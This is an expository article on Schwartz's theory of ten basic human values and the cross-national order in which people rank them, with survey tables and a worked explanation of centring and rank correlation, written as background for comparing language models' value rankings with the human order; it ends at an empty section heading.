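# The Pan-Cultural Hierarchy of Human Values Compared with the Value Rankings of Language Models

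## Ten basic values, how they relate and how they are ranked

The pan-cultural hierarchy of human values is the average order of importance that people in many nations give to ten broad goals, such as caring for those close to them, thinking for themselves or holding power over others. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reported that this order is much the same in most of the samples studied, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. Researchers have since given the same kind of questionnaire to language models and compared the resulting order with the human one. The comparison relies on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values and a small amount of arithmetic.

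A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by making such predictions one after another. A prompt is the text a user or researcher gives the model, such as a questionnaire item with a request for a number from 1 to 6. Instruction training is a later stage in which developers adjust the model on examples and judgements of good answers, so that it carries out requests instead of continuing the text.

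### What counts as a value

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, so a person who values independence gets upset when somebody threatens it. People also rank their values by importance. Most people value both honesty and wealth to some degree, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

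The phrase "across situations" separates values from attitudes and norms, which concern particular acts or objects. Honesty or obedience, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends. The difference matters for measurement. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey, discusses a popular four-item scale that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by their goals for their country. When researchers replaced its item about fighting rising prices with one about creating jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially, because the answers depended on whether people were worried about inflation or unemployment at the time.

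Schwartz derived ten basic values from three things any human group has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of the group. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, since conversations and groups don't last long if nobody restrains impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values, each with an item from his first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey. The last column shows the narrower values that a later revision of the theory divides some of them into.

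| Basic value | The goal it expresses | An item from the Schwartz Value Survey | Narrower values in the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently; choosing, creating, exploring | choosing own goals | thought, action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | an exciting life | undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure | undivided |
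| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | ambitious | undivided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth | dominance, resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society | social order | personal, societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of whatever would upset others or break social expectations | politeness | interpersonal, rules |
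| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | respect for tradition | undivided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is in frequent contact with | helpful | caring, dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | equality | concern, nature, tolerance |

Some of these values are easy to confuse. Benevolence covers one's own circle, while universalism covers strangers and the natural world. Achievement means performing well in the eyes of others, and power means holding a dominant position, whether or not one earned it. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents or a boss, while tradition means deferring to inherited religious and cultural ideas.

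Nobody can prove that ten values cover everything people care about, but Schwartz looked for gaps by inviting researchers in 18 countries to add items they thought his survey had missed. The added items correlated with the existing values as he expected, and no eleventh value emerged.

### The circle

The theory's more distinctive claim is that acting on one value often helps or hinders another. Someone who seeks novelty will probably neglect time-honoured customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Pursuing personal success tends to bring authority, so achievement is compatible with power. It may also leave less time for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. The table above lists them in that order, and its last row, universalism,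 is next to its first, self-direction, on the circle.

Two axes summarise the circle. One contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement), which concerns one's own interests, with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), which concerns the interests of others. The other contrasts openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. The theory specifies only the order of the values around the circle, not the distances between them, although the usual drawing spaces them evenly.

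To test the circle, researchers calculate how each value correlates with every other across many respondents. They then use multidimensional scaling to turn the table of correlations into a map, where values that the same people tend to rate high are close together and values that trade off against each other are far apart. Schwartz reports support for the circular arrangement in samples from 67 nations.

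The circle also predicts how other characteristics relate to values. If a characteristic correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others should decline step by step in both directions around the circle. Age mostly fits this pattern. Among some 35,000 people in 20 countries who took the European Social Survey, Schwartz found that age correlated most positively with tradition (0.33) and conformity (0.32), less with security (0.26), and most negatively with stimulation (−0.37) and hedonism (−0.33). Benevolence (0.13) and universalism (0.15) fell in between, slightly out of order.

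### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz had always described the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, that can be divided into as many values as is useful. For twenty years almost everyone used ten. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into 19. They re-examined maps of how individual questionnaire items clustered in 344 samples from 83 countries, looking for broad values whose items formed separate clusters that also made sense as separate goals. Six of the ten values split this way. Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition stayed whole, though achievement was defined more narrowly.

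Two further values filled gaps between neighbouring values. Face, the wish to keep up one's public image and avoid humiliation, lies between power and security. Humility, recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

Measuring societal and personal security separately can reveal differences that a single security score would hide. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for society's stability strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

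The evidence for the 19 values is good, with some weaknesses. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people, and their map of the pooled data reproduced the theorised order with no reversals. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, also recovered the 19 values, among 9,590 Chinese participants. The evidence is weaker for humility, whose three items were consistent enough to pass the usual threshold in only 4 of the 49 groups. To get ten scores from a questionnaire built for 19, researchers recombine the parts of the six divided values and leave out face and humility.

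### Two questionnaires

The 2001 result rests on the Schwartz Value Survey, which presents 56 or 57 abstract values, each with a short gloss, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each "as a guiding principle in MY life" on a scale from 7 (of supreme importance) through 3 (important) and 0 (not important) to −1 (opposed to my values). The scale has more points at the important end because people regard most values as at least mildly important, and pretests showed that they make finer distinctions there. Respondents first read a list and pick the values that matter most and least to them, and those choices anchor the remaining ratings. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, calls the survey problematic online because people have to read the lists before they rate single items.

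People can answer such a survey well only if they have abstract ideas about their own values and can report them, which adolescents and people with little schooling found difficult. Schwartz's second approach, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, avoids this problem by never mentioning values. Respondents read short descriptions of people and judge how similar each person is to them. "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. Earlier versions have 40 or 21 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses the one with 21.

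The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 values. Respondents rate how much the person in each portrait is like them, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). This scale also leans positive, because only points 1 and 2 express dissimilarity and points 3 to 6 express increasing similarity.

In both questionnaires, the score for a value is the average rating of the items that Schwartz assigned to it in advance. The number of items per value in the Schwartz Value Survey ranges from three for hedonism to eight for universalism, because universalism is a broader idea. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, rises as the ratings of a value's items become more strongly correlated. Schwartz and Cieciuch report an average alpha of 0.76 for the ten values with the PVQ-RR and 0.61 with the Schwartz Value Survey.

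### Why researchers centre the scores

People use rating scales differently. Suppose one respondent rates benevolence 6 and power 4, with an average of 5 over all values, while another rates them 4 and 2, with an average of 3. The raw numbers differ throughout, yet both people place benevolence one point above their own average and power one point below it. Centring brings this out by subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of that respondent's value scores:

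centred score = value score − the respondent's average rating

Schwartz argues that values affect behaviour through trade-offs, so researchers should centre the scores to measure relative importance. He illustrates this with an experiment in which 90 students in Israel filled in the Schwartz Value Survey and then chose how to divide money between themselves and an unnamed partner. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice. The share was between 35% and 43% in each of the other groups, including the students who rated both values high.

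In their 2001 comparison, Schwartz and Bardi applied the same idea to whole samples, shifting each sample's averages to centre on 4.00, roughly the mean across all cultures. Even so, the same questionnaire score need not reflect the same strength of a value everywhere, as Schwartz and Cieciuch found in later data on 49 groups. They concluded that researchers can compare the order of values across groups, and the links between values and other variables, but not the averages themselves.

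A respondent's average rating may be more than noise. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person who rates everything low may not be guided much by values, which could matter for outcomes such as well-being. In the five samples they compared, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among raw value scores were positive, which looks odd given that the theory describes many conflicts between values. The largest pattern in the raw data was that some people rate everything higher than others do, and centring removes almost exactly that pattern. With centred data, the map of values came closer to a circle.

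Centring subtracts the same amount from all of a person's ratings, so it doesn't change that person's ranking of values or the ranking of a sample's averages. It does affect correlations, and therefore any conclusion about the circle.

### Comparing two orders

Most comparisons between models and people come down to Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). One ranks the ten values in each list from 1 to 10, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each value, squares the differences and adds them up. With n values and no ties:

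ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For ten values, this reduces to 1 − (sum of the squared differences) / 165. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and a result near 0 means that knowing one order is little or no help in guessing the other. Tied values share the average of the places they occupy, and the coefficient is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks.

The rank correlation ρ between two lists of the ten values is 0.99 if the only difference is that two neighbours have swapped places. If power moves from last place to first, ρ falls to 0.45, although the other nine values stay in the same order. If only the first and last values trade places, ρ is 0.02. Because ρ is calculated from squared differences in rank, one long move lowers it far more than several short ones. It also ignores the gaps between scores, so a list in which benevolence leads by a tiny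 margin and one in which it leads by two points count as the same if the order is the same. The ordinary correlation, which some researchers also calculate on the average scores, does respond to the gaps.

### Structure and priorities

Value priorities are how important each value is to a person, group or model relative to the other values. Value structure is the pattern of which values people tend to rate high together and which they trade off. Priorities come from averages and structure comes from correlations across respondents, and either can change without the other.

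Take four people who rate benevolence, universalism and power from 1 to 6. The numbers are invented, and tidier than any real data.

| | Original ratings (benevolence, universalism, power) | Power raised by 4 for everyone | Original ratings, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Person 2 | 5, 4, 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 2 |
| Person 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 6 | 4, 3, 1 |
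| Person 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 6 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Average | 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 |
| Correlation, benevolence and universalism | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation, benevolence and power | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the original ratings, benevolence ranks first and power last, and people who care more about benevolence care less about power. Adding 4 to everyone's power rating moves power to first place but does not change the correlations, because a correlation depends only on how each person stands relative to the others, and everyone's power rating rises by the same amount. Centring would not alter this result.

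The last column comes from shuffling each value's raw ratings among the four people. Each value keeps the same four numbers, so its average and its place in the ranking don't change. The correlations between values disappear because the universalism rating in a row is no longer related to the benevolence rating beside it. This particular shuffle makes them exactly zero, and a random shuffle of a large sample would make them close to zero.

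Centring produces negative correlations even in the shuffled case. Each person's centred scores sum to zero, so if one goes up the rest must on average go down. With ten unrelated values that vary equally, centring alone produces a correlation of −1/9 between every pair. Negative correlations in centred data are therefore not enough to show structure, and opposites on the circle must also correlate more negatively than neighbours do.

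A model's answers could thus match the human order closely without forming the circle of values, or form the circle clearly but rank power first. The theory allows for the second case among people, since Schwartz and Bardi note that individuals and groups may differ a great deal in the importance they give to values while the same oppositions and compatibilities organise them. The circle does not require people to agree on the order, so the agreement found in most nations was a separate discovery.

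If a respondent gives the same answers every time, one completed questionnaire is enough to rank their values and calculate a rank correlation with the human order. Repeating the questionnaire does not show how the values relate to each other, because the formula for the correlation between two values divides by the spread of their ratings, which is zero here. A language model that has not been given a persona may come close to being such a respondent, so researchers who study the structure of a model's values have it answer as many different people.

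## Surveys across nations: the order most samples share

The order of human values that researchers compare with language models' rankings comes from Schwartz and Bardi's analysis of questionnaires that dozens of researchers collected between 1988 and 1998. Respondents in 63 nations filled in the Schwartz Value Survey in one of 39 language versions.

The most important samples came from 13 nations and were meant to represent the adults of a country or of one region in it. They ranged from 170 people in Jerusalem to 3,120 in two national surveys in Finland. But the Chinese sample consists only of factory workers in Shanghai, the Dutch one of employed men, and the South African one of employed white people in Midrand. None of the samples came from North America or black Africa.

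Schwartz and Bardi then looked for the same order among about 14,000 school teachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. Teachers are the largest occupational group in most societies and presumably pass values on, and students are the group researchers study most often. Both groups have more schooling than the general public, so a similar order in all three sets would make it less likely that the result depends on who took part.

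The table gives the average ratings after centring each sample on 4.00, with ranks in brackets. Every nation counts equally, whatever the size of its sample. The last column shows how much the averages differ among the 13 nations.

| Basic value | General samples (13 nations) | Teachers (56 nations) | Students (54 nations) | Standard deviation, general samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 (1) | 4.68 (1) | 4.59 (1) | 0.27 |
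| Self-direction | 4.42 (2.5) | 4.45 (2) | 4.58 (2) | 0.27 |
| Universalism | 4.42 (2.5) | 4.41 (3) | 4.25 (3) | 0.18 |
| Security | 4.38 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 3.99 (5) | 0.42 |
| Conformity | 4.19 (5) | 4.17 (5) | 3.98 (6) | 0.47 |
| Achievement | 3.85 (6) | 3.85 (6) | 4.02 (4) | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 (7) | 3.41 (7) | 3.82 (7) | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 (8) | 2.92 (9) | 3.43 (8) | 0.39 |
| Tradition | 2.85 (9) | 3.02 (8) | 2.73 (9) | 0.55 |
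| Power | 2.35 (10) | 2.38 (10) | 2.39 (10) | 0.41 |

The gaps between the ten values vary in size. In the general samples, self-direction, universalism and security do not differ significantly from one another, so security belongs at the top almost as much as the other two, which people usually name alongside benevolence. Achievement and hedonism don't differ significantly either. The order is much clearer at the bottom, where stimulation scores 0.65 below hedonism and power scores half a point below tradition. Nations also agree less about tradition and hedonism than about universalism, with national averages that vary about three times as much.

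The three sets give almost the same order. The squared rank differences between the students and the general samples add up to 6.5, so their rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6.5/165 = 0.96. Most of the difference comes from achievement, which students place fourth. For teachers, ρ is 0.98. Nearly half of the teacher samples came from Europe, which could have skewed the worldwide average, but when Schwartz and Bardi weighted eight world regions equally, the order of the ten values stayed exactly the same for teachers and for students.

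Teachers and students rank the ten values in a similar order (ρ = 0.95), but their ratings differ significantly on eight of them. Students rate stimulation 0.51 higher and hedonism 0.41 higher, while teachers rate tradition 0.29 higher and security 0.26 higher. Schwartz and Bardi find this unsurprising, since teachers are older and more tied to established institutions.

### How closely single nations follow the average

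An average order can exist even if hardly any nation shares it. If half of all nations put tradition first and the other half put it last, tradition would land in the middle of the average order, though no nation ranked it there. Schwartz and Bardi therefore correlated the ten ratings in each national sample with the average ratings of the other samples in its set. Including the sample itself in that average would have inflated the correlation.

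Among the 13 general samples, the correlations ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans, with a mean of 0.92. The mean was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Across all three sets, 102 of the 123 national samples, or 83%, correlated at least 0.80 with the average.

These are Pearson correlations. The rank correlations are somewhat lower, with medians of 0.91 for the general samples, 0.88 for teachers and 0.82 for students. The student figure is probably lower because achievement, security and conformity lie within 0.04 of one another in the student average, so small differences in a nation's ratings can reorder them.

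Agreement with the average was high in every region except Africa:

| Region | Mean correlation, teachers | Mean correlation, students |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| North America | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Western Europe | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Middle East | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Oceania | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| East Asia | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Africa | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Outside Africa, nations resemble their own region barely more than they resemble the world. In the four other regions with enough data, correlations within the region were on average only 0.01 higher than correlations with the worldwide order. The difference should be larger if neighbouring countries shared values simply because ideas spread across borders. This comparison can't rule out influences that reach everywhere, such as modern schooling, which teachers and students have in common wherever they live.

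### Where the order fails

All the black African teacher and student samples rated conformity higher than any other value and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The poorest match was in Uganda, where the correlation with the average was 0.70 for teachers and 0.57 for students. The mean correlation for African students was 0.73, but this includes South Africa, whose students in this study were white and correlated 0.84. The mean for the other five nations would be about 0.70.

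Schwartz and Bardi accept that unreliable answers probably account for part of the poor fit, since respondents in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, did not clearly distinguish several of the ten values. Unreliable answers don't explain all of it, because the African samples agreed closely with one another, at 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students, and random errors would have lowered that agreement. So African teachers and students appear to share an order of their own.

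Nations whose rankings closely match the average can still differ from it on particular values. For example, teachers in Singapore ranked security first, and American students ranked universalism seventh.

### Why this order?

Schwartz and Bardi explain the order by what groups need to survive. Parents, teachers and leaders encourage the values that keep a group working, and people who adopt these values act on them even when nobody is watching. Groups most need cooperation among people who live closely together. Next, they need members to do productive work and solve problems. Finally, members need some room to satisfy their own desires, because people who never get what they want stop contributing.

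Benevolence serves the need for cooperation most directly, and children learn it early, in the family. Universalism extends good will to outsiders, which helps in schools and workplaces. It matters less where people deal mostly with their own circle, and can threaten solidarity when groups are in conflict. Self-direction ranks high because people who think for themselves find better ways to get the work done and enjoy doing it, without having to take anything from others.

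The values in the middle have mixed effects. Security and conformity prevent conflict, but they also restrain people and favour the status quo. Achievement motivates people to work, but someone intent on proving their own worth can be a difficult colleague. Hedonism and stimulation mainly serve the individual and do the group little harm. Power also serves the individual, but people who pursue it often dominate or exploit others, which damages the relations that groups need most.

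Tradition's low ranking is harder to explain, since shared customs help hold groups together. Schwartz and Bardi argue that tradition mostly concerns commitment to abstract beliefs and symbols, which play little part in the everyday behaviour that people have an interest in controlling.

They offer all this as conjecture and say there are no definitive empirical answers. The caution is justified because they knew the order before they explained it, and their account could fit other orders too. If tradition had come third, they could have explained that equally well by its contribution to solidarity. They also mention self-determination theory, a theory of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that people find closeness to others and autonomy satisfying in themselves, but not money, fame and power. This would explain why benevolence and self-direction are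 near the top and power is at the bottom, but not the order of the middle values.

Schwartz and Bardi explain the exceptions by the same logic. The African respondents grew up in nations where the average household had more than ten people, often from several generations and with children of different mothers. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people can live together in households that large only if they follow rules and obey authority, which makes conformity essential. Benevolence may weaken because it is harder to identify closely with so many different relatives. Self-direction disrupts a crowded household, and children without privacy may find it hard to see themselves as independent. Groups whose daily tasks are routine also have less need for new ideas.

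This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. These nations had the largest households and highest birth rates in the study, but they also had other things in common, including little industry. Schwartz and Bardi doubt that industrialisation is the main factor, because teachers in France (0.74) and Switzerland (0.73) also matched the average rather poorly. That argument is weak, since French and African teachers may differ from the average in different ways. Schwartz and Bardi also conclude that the usual order probably rests on requirements present in all societies that are "at least minimally industrialized", so they do not claim that every human society shares it.

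Comparing people from large and small households in the same country would be a better test, but they report no such comparison. They also do not extend the explanation to the Filipino students, whose correlation was 0.69. Teachers in the Philippines reached 0.86, and the gap between the two groups would be odd if household size were the main cause.

### The choice of items

Schwartz and Bardi give three reasons to doubt that the order depends on which items represent each value, with power, for example, coming last only because its items sound unpleasant. First, they chose items for the goal each one expresses, without considering how important people would find it. Second, the 39 language versions use somewhat different words and still yield similar orders. Third, the order held up fairly well when they split the items at random into two shorter questionnaires.

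The argument from translation is the weakest of these, because the translators were trying to reproduce the same items. Changing the questionnaire is more informative. When 200 Israeli students answered both the Schwartz Value Survey and a very different new instrument, the average ratings of the ten values correlated 0.95. People also put power at or near the bottom both in the original survey, which lists plain nouns such as "wealth" and "authority", and in the PVQ-RR, which describes someone who wants to be the one who tells others what to do.

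Neither reply addresses values missing from the list, since people can only rank what a questionnaire asks about. Schwartz looked for an eleventh value and found none, but De Wet et al. (2022) quote his 1994 admission that the question "cannot be answered definitively". Some societies may care a great deal about something that fits none of the ten values well. The pan-cultural hierarchy would then rank the values that people share and could miss a society's first priority.

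### Lip service and social desirability

Schwartz and Bardi rely mainly on evidence about behaviour to answer the objection that people may say they value kindness because it sounds good. Researchers in countries including Brazil, China, Finland and Israel had found that answers to the same questionnaire correlated as expected with how people voted, what they bought, which university subject or medical specialty they chose, whether they cooperated and how they treated the environment. Ratings given only because they sound good would not predict these behaviours.

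A second line of evidence concerns social desirability, the tendency to answer in ways that win approval. Psychologists measure it with questions about small faults that almost everyone has, assuming that someone who admits to none is trying to look good. In *Value priorities and social desirability* (1997), Schwartz and three colleagues tested whether this tendency distorts value ratings or reflects real motives. If it is only a style of answering, people who score high on it should rate all values as more important and copy the priorities of those around them. If it reflects what people want, high scorers should care more about values that promote social harmony, such as conformity, security, benevolence and tradition.

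The study's subtitle, "much substance, some style", summarises its findings. In Schwartz and Bardi's summary of the evidence, which came from Finland and Israel, people who presented themselves as having the qualities their group admires were no more likely than others to report that values were important. The tendency to seek approval also did not correlate consistently with the values at the top of the pan-cultural order. Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, repeated the exercise with other value questionnaires and distinguished impression management, a deliberate effort to look good to others, from self-deceptive enhancement, a flattering view of oneself that a person sincerely holds. They also found mostly substance and only "a little bit of style".

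These results are good evidence that the ratings capture differences between people, but weaker evidence for the order itself, because they all rest on correlations across respondents, which don't change when everyone's rating rises by the same amount. If everyone overstated their benevolence by one point, it would predict cooperative behaviour just as well, but it could rank too high. Evidence that the ratings predict behaviour therefore can't show that the average person cares more about benevolence than about power.

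Researchers can look for such a shared bias by asking people about others as well as themselves. *On being better than average in values* describes a survey in which 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia answered the 57 portraits twice, once for themselves and once for most other people. The paper is about the better-than-average effect, the tendency to see oneself as superior to most others. If respondents everywhere exaggerate how much they hold the same admired values, those values will rise in every national average, and the nations will agree for a reason that has little to do with their priorities. The published correlations do not show how much of the 2.4-point gap between benevolence and power comes from this bias.

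Schwartz and Bardi argue that groups teach the values that help them function, and that these values are socially desirable by definition. They would therefore expect people to admire the values at the top, and they explain the order by explaining why some values are more desirable than others across nations. The remaining objection is that people may overstate how strongly they hold the values they admire.

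### Abstract ratings

Schwartz and Bardi accept that rating abstract words does not suit everyone. To find out where the task had failed, they checked whether each sample's answers showed roughly the circular pattern the theory predicts. All 13 general samples passed, as did 104 of the 110 teacher and student samples. The six that failed came mostly from places where the order of values also differed.

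Results from Uganda show that the questionnaire's abstract wording was part of the problem. In *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues gave an early version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which uses concrete portraits instead of abstract words, to 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14 and to representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians. In all three countries, respondents distinguished the values well enough to produce a pattern close to the theoretical circle.

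The older survey may also have been less reliable than the 2001 check suggested. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite an analysis by the psychologist Ronald Fischer, who compared the map of values in each of 53 teacher samples with their joint map. The average similarity was 0.525, on an index where a score below 0.85 indicates a different pattern. With the PVQ-RR, the average across 49 groups was 0.953. But Fischer's result concerns the structure of values, while the pan-cultural hierarchy concerns their priority. Errors in individual answers weaken correlations but partly cancel out when a researcher averages hundreds of people, so a questionnaire that produces a poor map can still produce roughly the right order.

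### National averages and individual people

The correlations of about 0.9 are between the average ratings of whole samples. Individuals agree with one another much less. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* reports an analysis that sorted respondents in two rounds of the European Social Survey by the value they put first. Universalism was typically the most common first choice in Europe, but only 32.0% of people put it first in Finland, where it was most popular, and only 2.0% did in Lithuania. Some respondents could not be classified because their preferences did not fit the circle of values, including 18.7% of those in Sweden and 54.0% in Israel.

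Agreement about power is much stronger, even among individuals. The share of people who put power first was highest in Russia, at 1.9%, and was only 0.1% in Germany. So a typical European probably ranks power low, but this doesn't show that a typical European ranks all the values in the pan-cultural order.

Some of the variation comes from age. Surveys done at a single time can't separate the effect of growing older from the effect of belonging to an earlier generation. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) therefore used two German studies that questioned the same people repeatedly for 18 years or more. One followed 1,209 highly educated supporters of the peace movement, and the other a representative sample of 19,566 people. Values kept changing until about the age of 40. As people got older, self-transcendence and conservation became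 more important to them, and self-enhancement less important. The larger study is only indirect evidence, because its questions were about life goals, such as owning a house or having children, and weren't based on Schwartz's theory.

If values shift in this way, the order in a sample depends partly on its members' ages. A student sample and a national sample from the same country should therefore differ somewhat, even if the country's culture has not changed.

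### Later surveys

The largest later dataset covers 49 cultural groups, and Schwartz and Cieciuch used it to test the PVQ-RR. Researchers in each country recruited their own participants between 2017 and 2020, and most of the groups are convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach. The groups range in size from 226 Romanians to 6,867 Americans, and 59% of all participants were women.

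Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to publish norms, the reference averages for judging a new group, because they think norms would be misleading. The data lack scalar invariance, which is needed to compare the averages of different groups. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, describe earlier work on the European Social Survey in which researchers could distinguish only seven values and found no scalar invariance even for those.

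Schwartz and Cieciuch give the middle of the range across groups rather than norms. Each row in the table shows a value's centred average, where zero is the group's own average, in the groups at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

| Refined value | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
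| Self-direction: action | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Universalism: concern | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Security: societal | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Security: personal | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Achievement | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Face | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Universalism: nature | −0.24 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
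| Stimulation | −0.29 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | −0.34 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Humility | −0.33 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Conformity: rules | −0.46 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Tradition | −0.94 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| Power: resources | −1.59 | −1.33 | −0.99 |
| Power: dominance | −1.56 | −1.40 | −1.11 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch describe the result as similar to the one from 2001, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism most important and tradition and power least. Their description is right about the top and bottom of the ranking. Both kinds of power are rated so low that a group at the 75th percentile for either one still rates it lower than a group at the 25th percentile for tradition rates tradition.

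The middle of the order has changed, though. Averaging the medians of the narrower values gives a rough order of the original ten: benevolence, self-direction, security, universalism, hedonism, achievement, stimulation, conformity, tradition, power. Its rank correlation with the order in the 13 general samples of 2001 is about 0.89. Conformity has dropped from fifth place to eighth, and hedonism has risen from seventh to fifth. Universalism now comes just behind security, because people care much less about protecting nature than about justice and tolerance. The two datasets used different questionnaires, included different kinds of people and are about twenty years apart, so it is impossible to say which of these differences caused the changes.

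The lack of scalar invariance could also affect the order of values, although Schwartz and Cieciuch consider that order comparable across groups. If people in one country rate the conformity items systematically higher than people elsewhere with the same values, conformity may move past the values just above it in that country's ranking. Such bias is unlikely to move power from last place, but it could easily reorder values whose ratings differ by a tenth of a point.

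In other recent samples, too, the lowest-ranked values vary less than the highest-ranked ones. *Values as motivating factors for representatives of generation Z* reports that young Czechs and Slovaks put benevolence first and universalism second. They ranked hedonism third, ahead of self-direction and security, and gave little importance to conformity and power.

The clearest exception to the usual top value comes from China. Wang and colleagues collected their questionnaires there in 2023 and 2024 and found that societal security came first. It ranked first among both men and women and in every age group except people aged 31 to 40, who put personal security ahead of it. Caring for close others came second overall and protecting nature third, while both kinds of power came last in every group. Wang and colleagues think societal security came first because of patriotism, the weight Chinese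 culture gives to social order, and the state's protective measures during the pandemic. Their sample is young. About 70% of the participants whose age and sex they recorded were 20 or under.

China also fit the average loosely in the 2001 data, where its teachers correlated 0.75 with the average and its students 0.81. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier Chinese study of 2,569 respondents in which compliance with rules came first and societal security fourth, so the top of the order varies even among Chinese samples. In the newer data, the two halves of benevolence are far apart, with caring second and dependability twelfth. Societal security ranks above caring and personal security ranks above dependability, so combining the narrower values into the original ten would put security ahead of benevolence.

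## What a correlation with the human order shows

A group of people can have quite unusual priorities even when its ranking of the ten values correlates 0.8 with the general human one, so a correlation of 0.8 does not by itself show that a model's priorities are close to the human ones. Schwartz and Bardi describe a sample of 149 Singapore teachers from 1992 and a combined sample of 1,688 students from five American universities. The average ratings in both groups have a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the average of the other nations.

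The distances in the table show how far each group's rating is above or below the average for its own set (teachers or students), in standard deviations of the national samples.

| Basic value | Singapore teachers' rank | Average teacher rank | Distance | US students' rank | Average student rank | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 2 | −1.5 | 4 | 2 | −0.7 |
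| Universalism | 4 | 3 | −0.5 | 7 | 3 | −1.7 |
| Security | 1 | 4 | +1.2 | 6 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Conformity | 3 | 5 | +0.8 | 5 | 6 | +0.4 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | −0.7 | 2 | 4 | +1.7 |
| Hedonism | 8 | 7 | −0.8 | 3 | 7 | +1.1 |
| Stimulation | 9 | 9 | −0.3 | 8 | 8 | +0.3 |
| Tradition | 7 | 8 | +1.2 | 9 | 9 | +0.3 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | +0.2 | 10 | 10 | +0.7 |

For Singapore, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 26/165 = 0.84. For the American students, they add up to 42, so ρ = 0.75. The two groups differ from the average in different directions, so they agree with each other much less than with the average. Their ratings correlate at only 0.47 and their ranks at 0.48.

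### Agreeing in order and matching the norm

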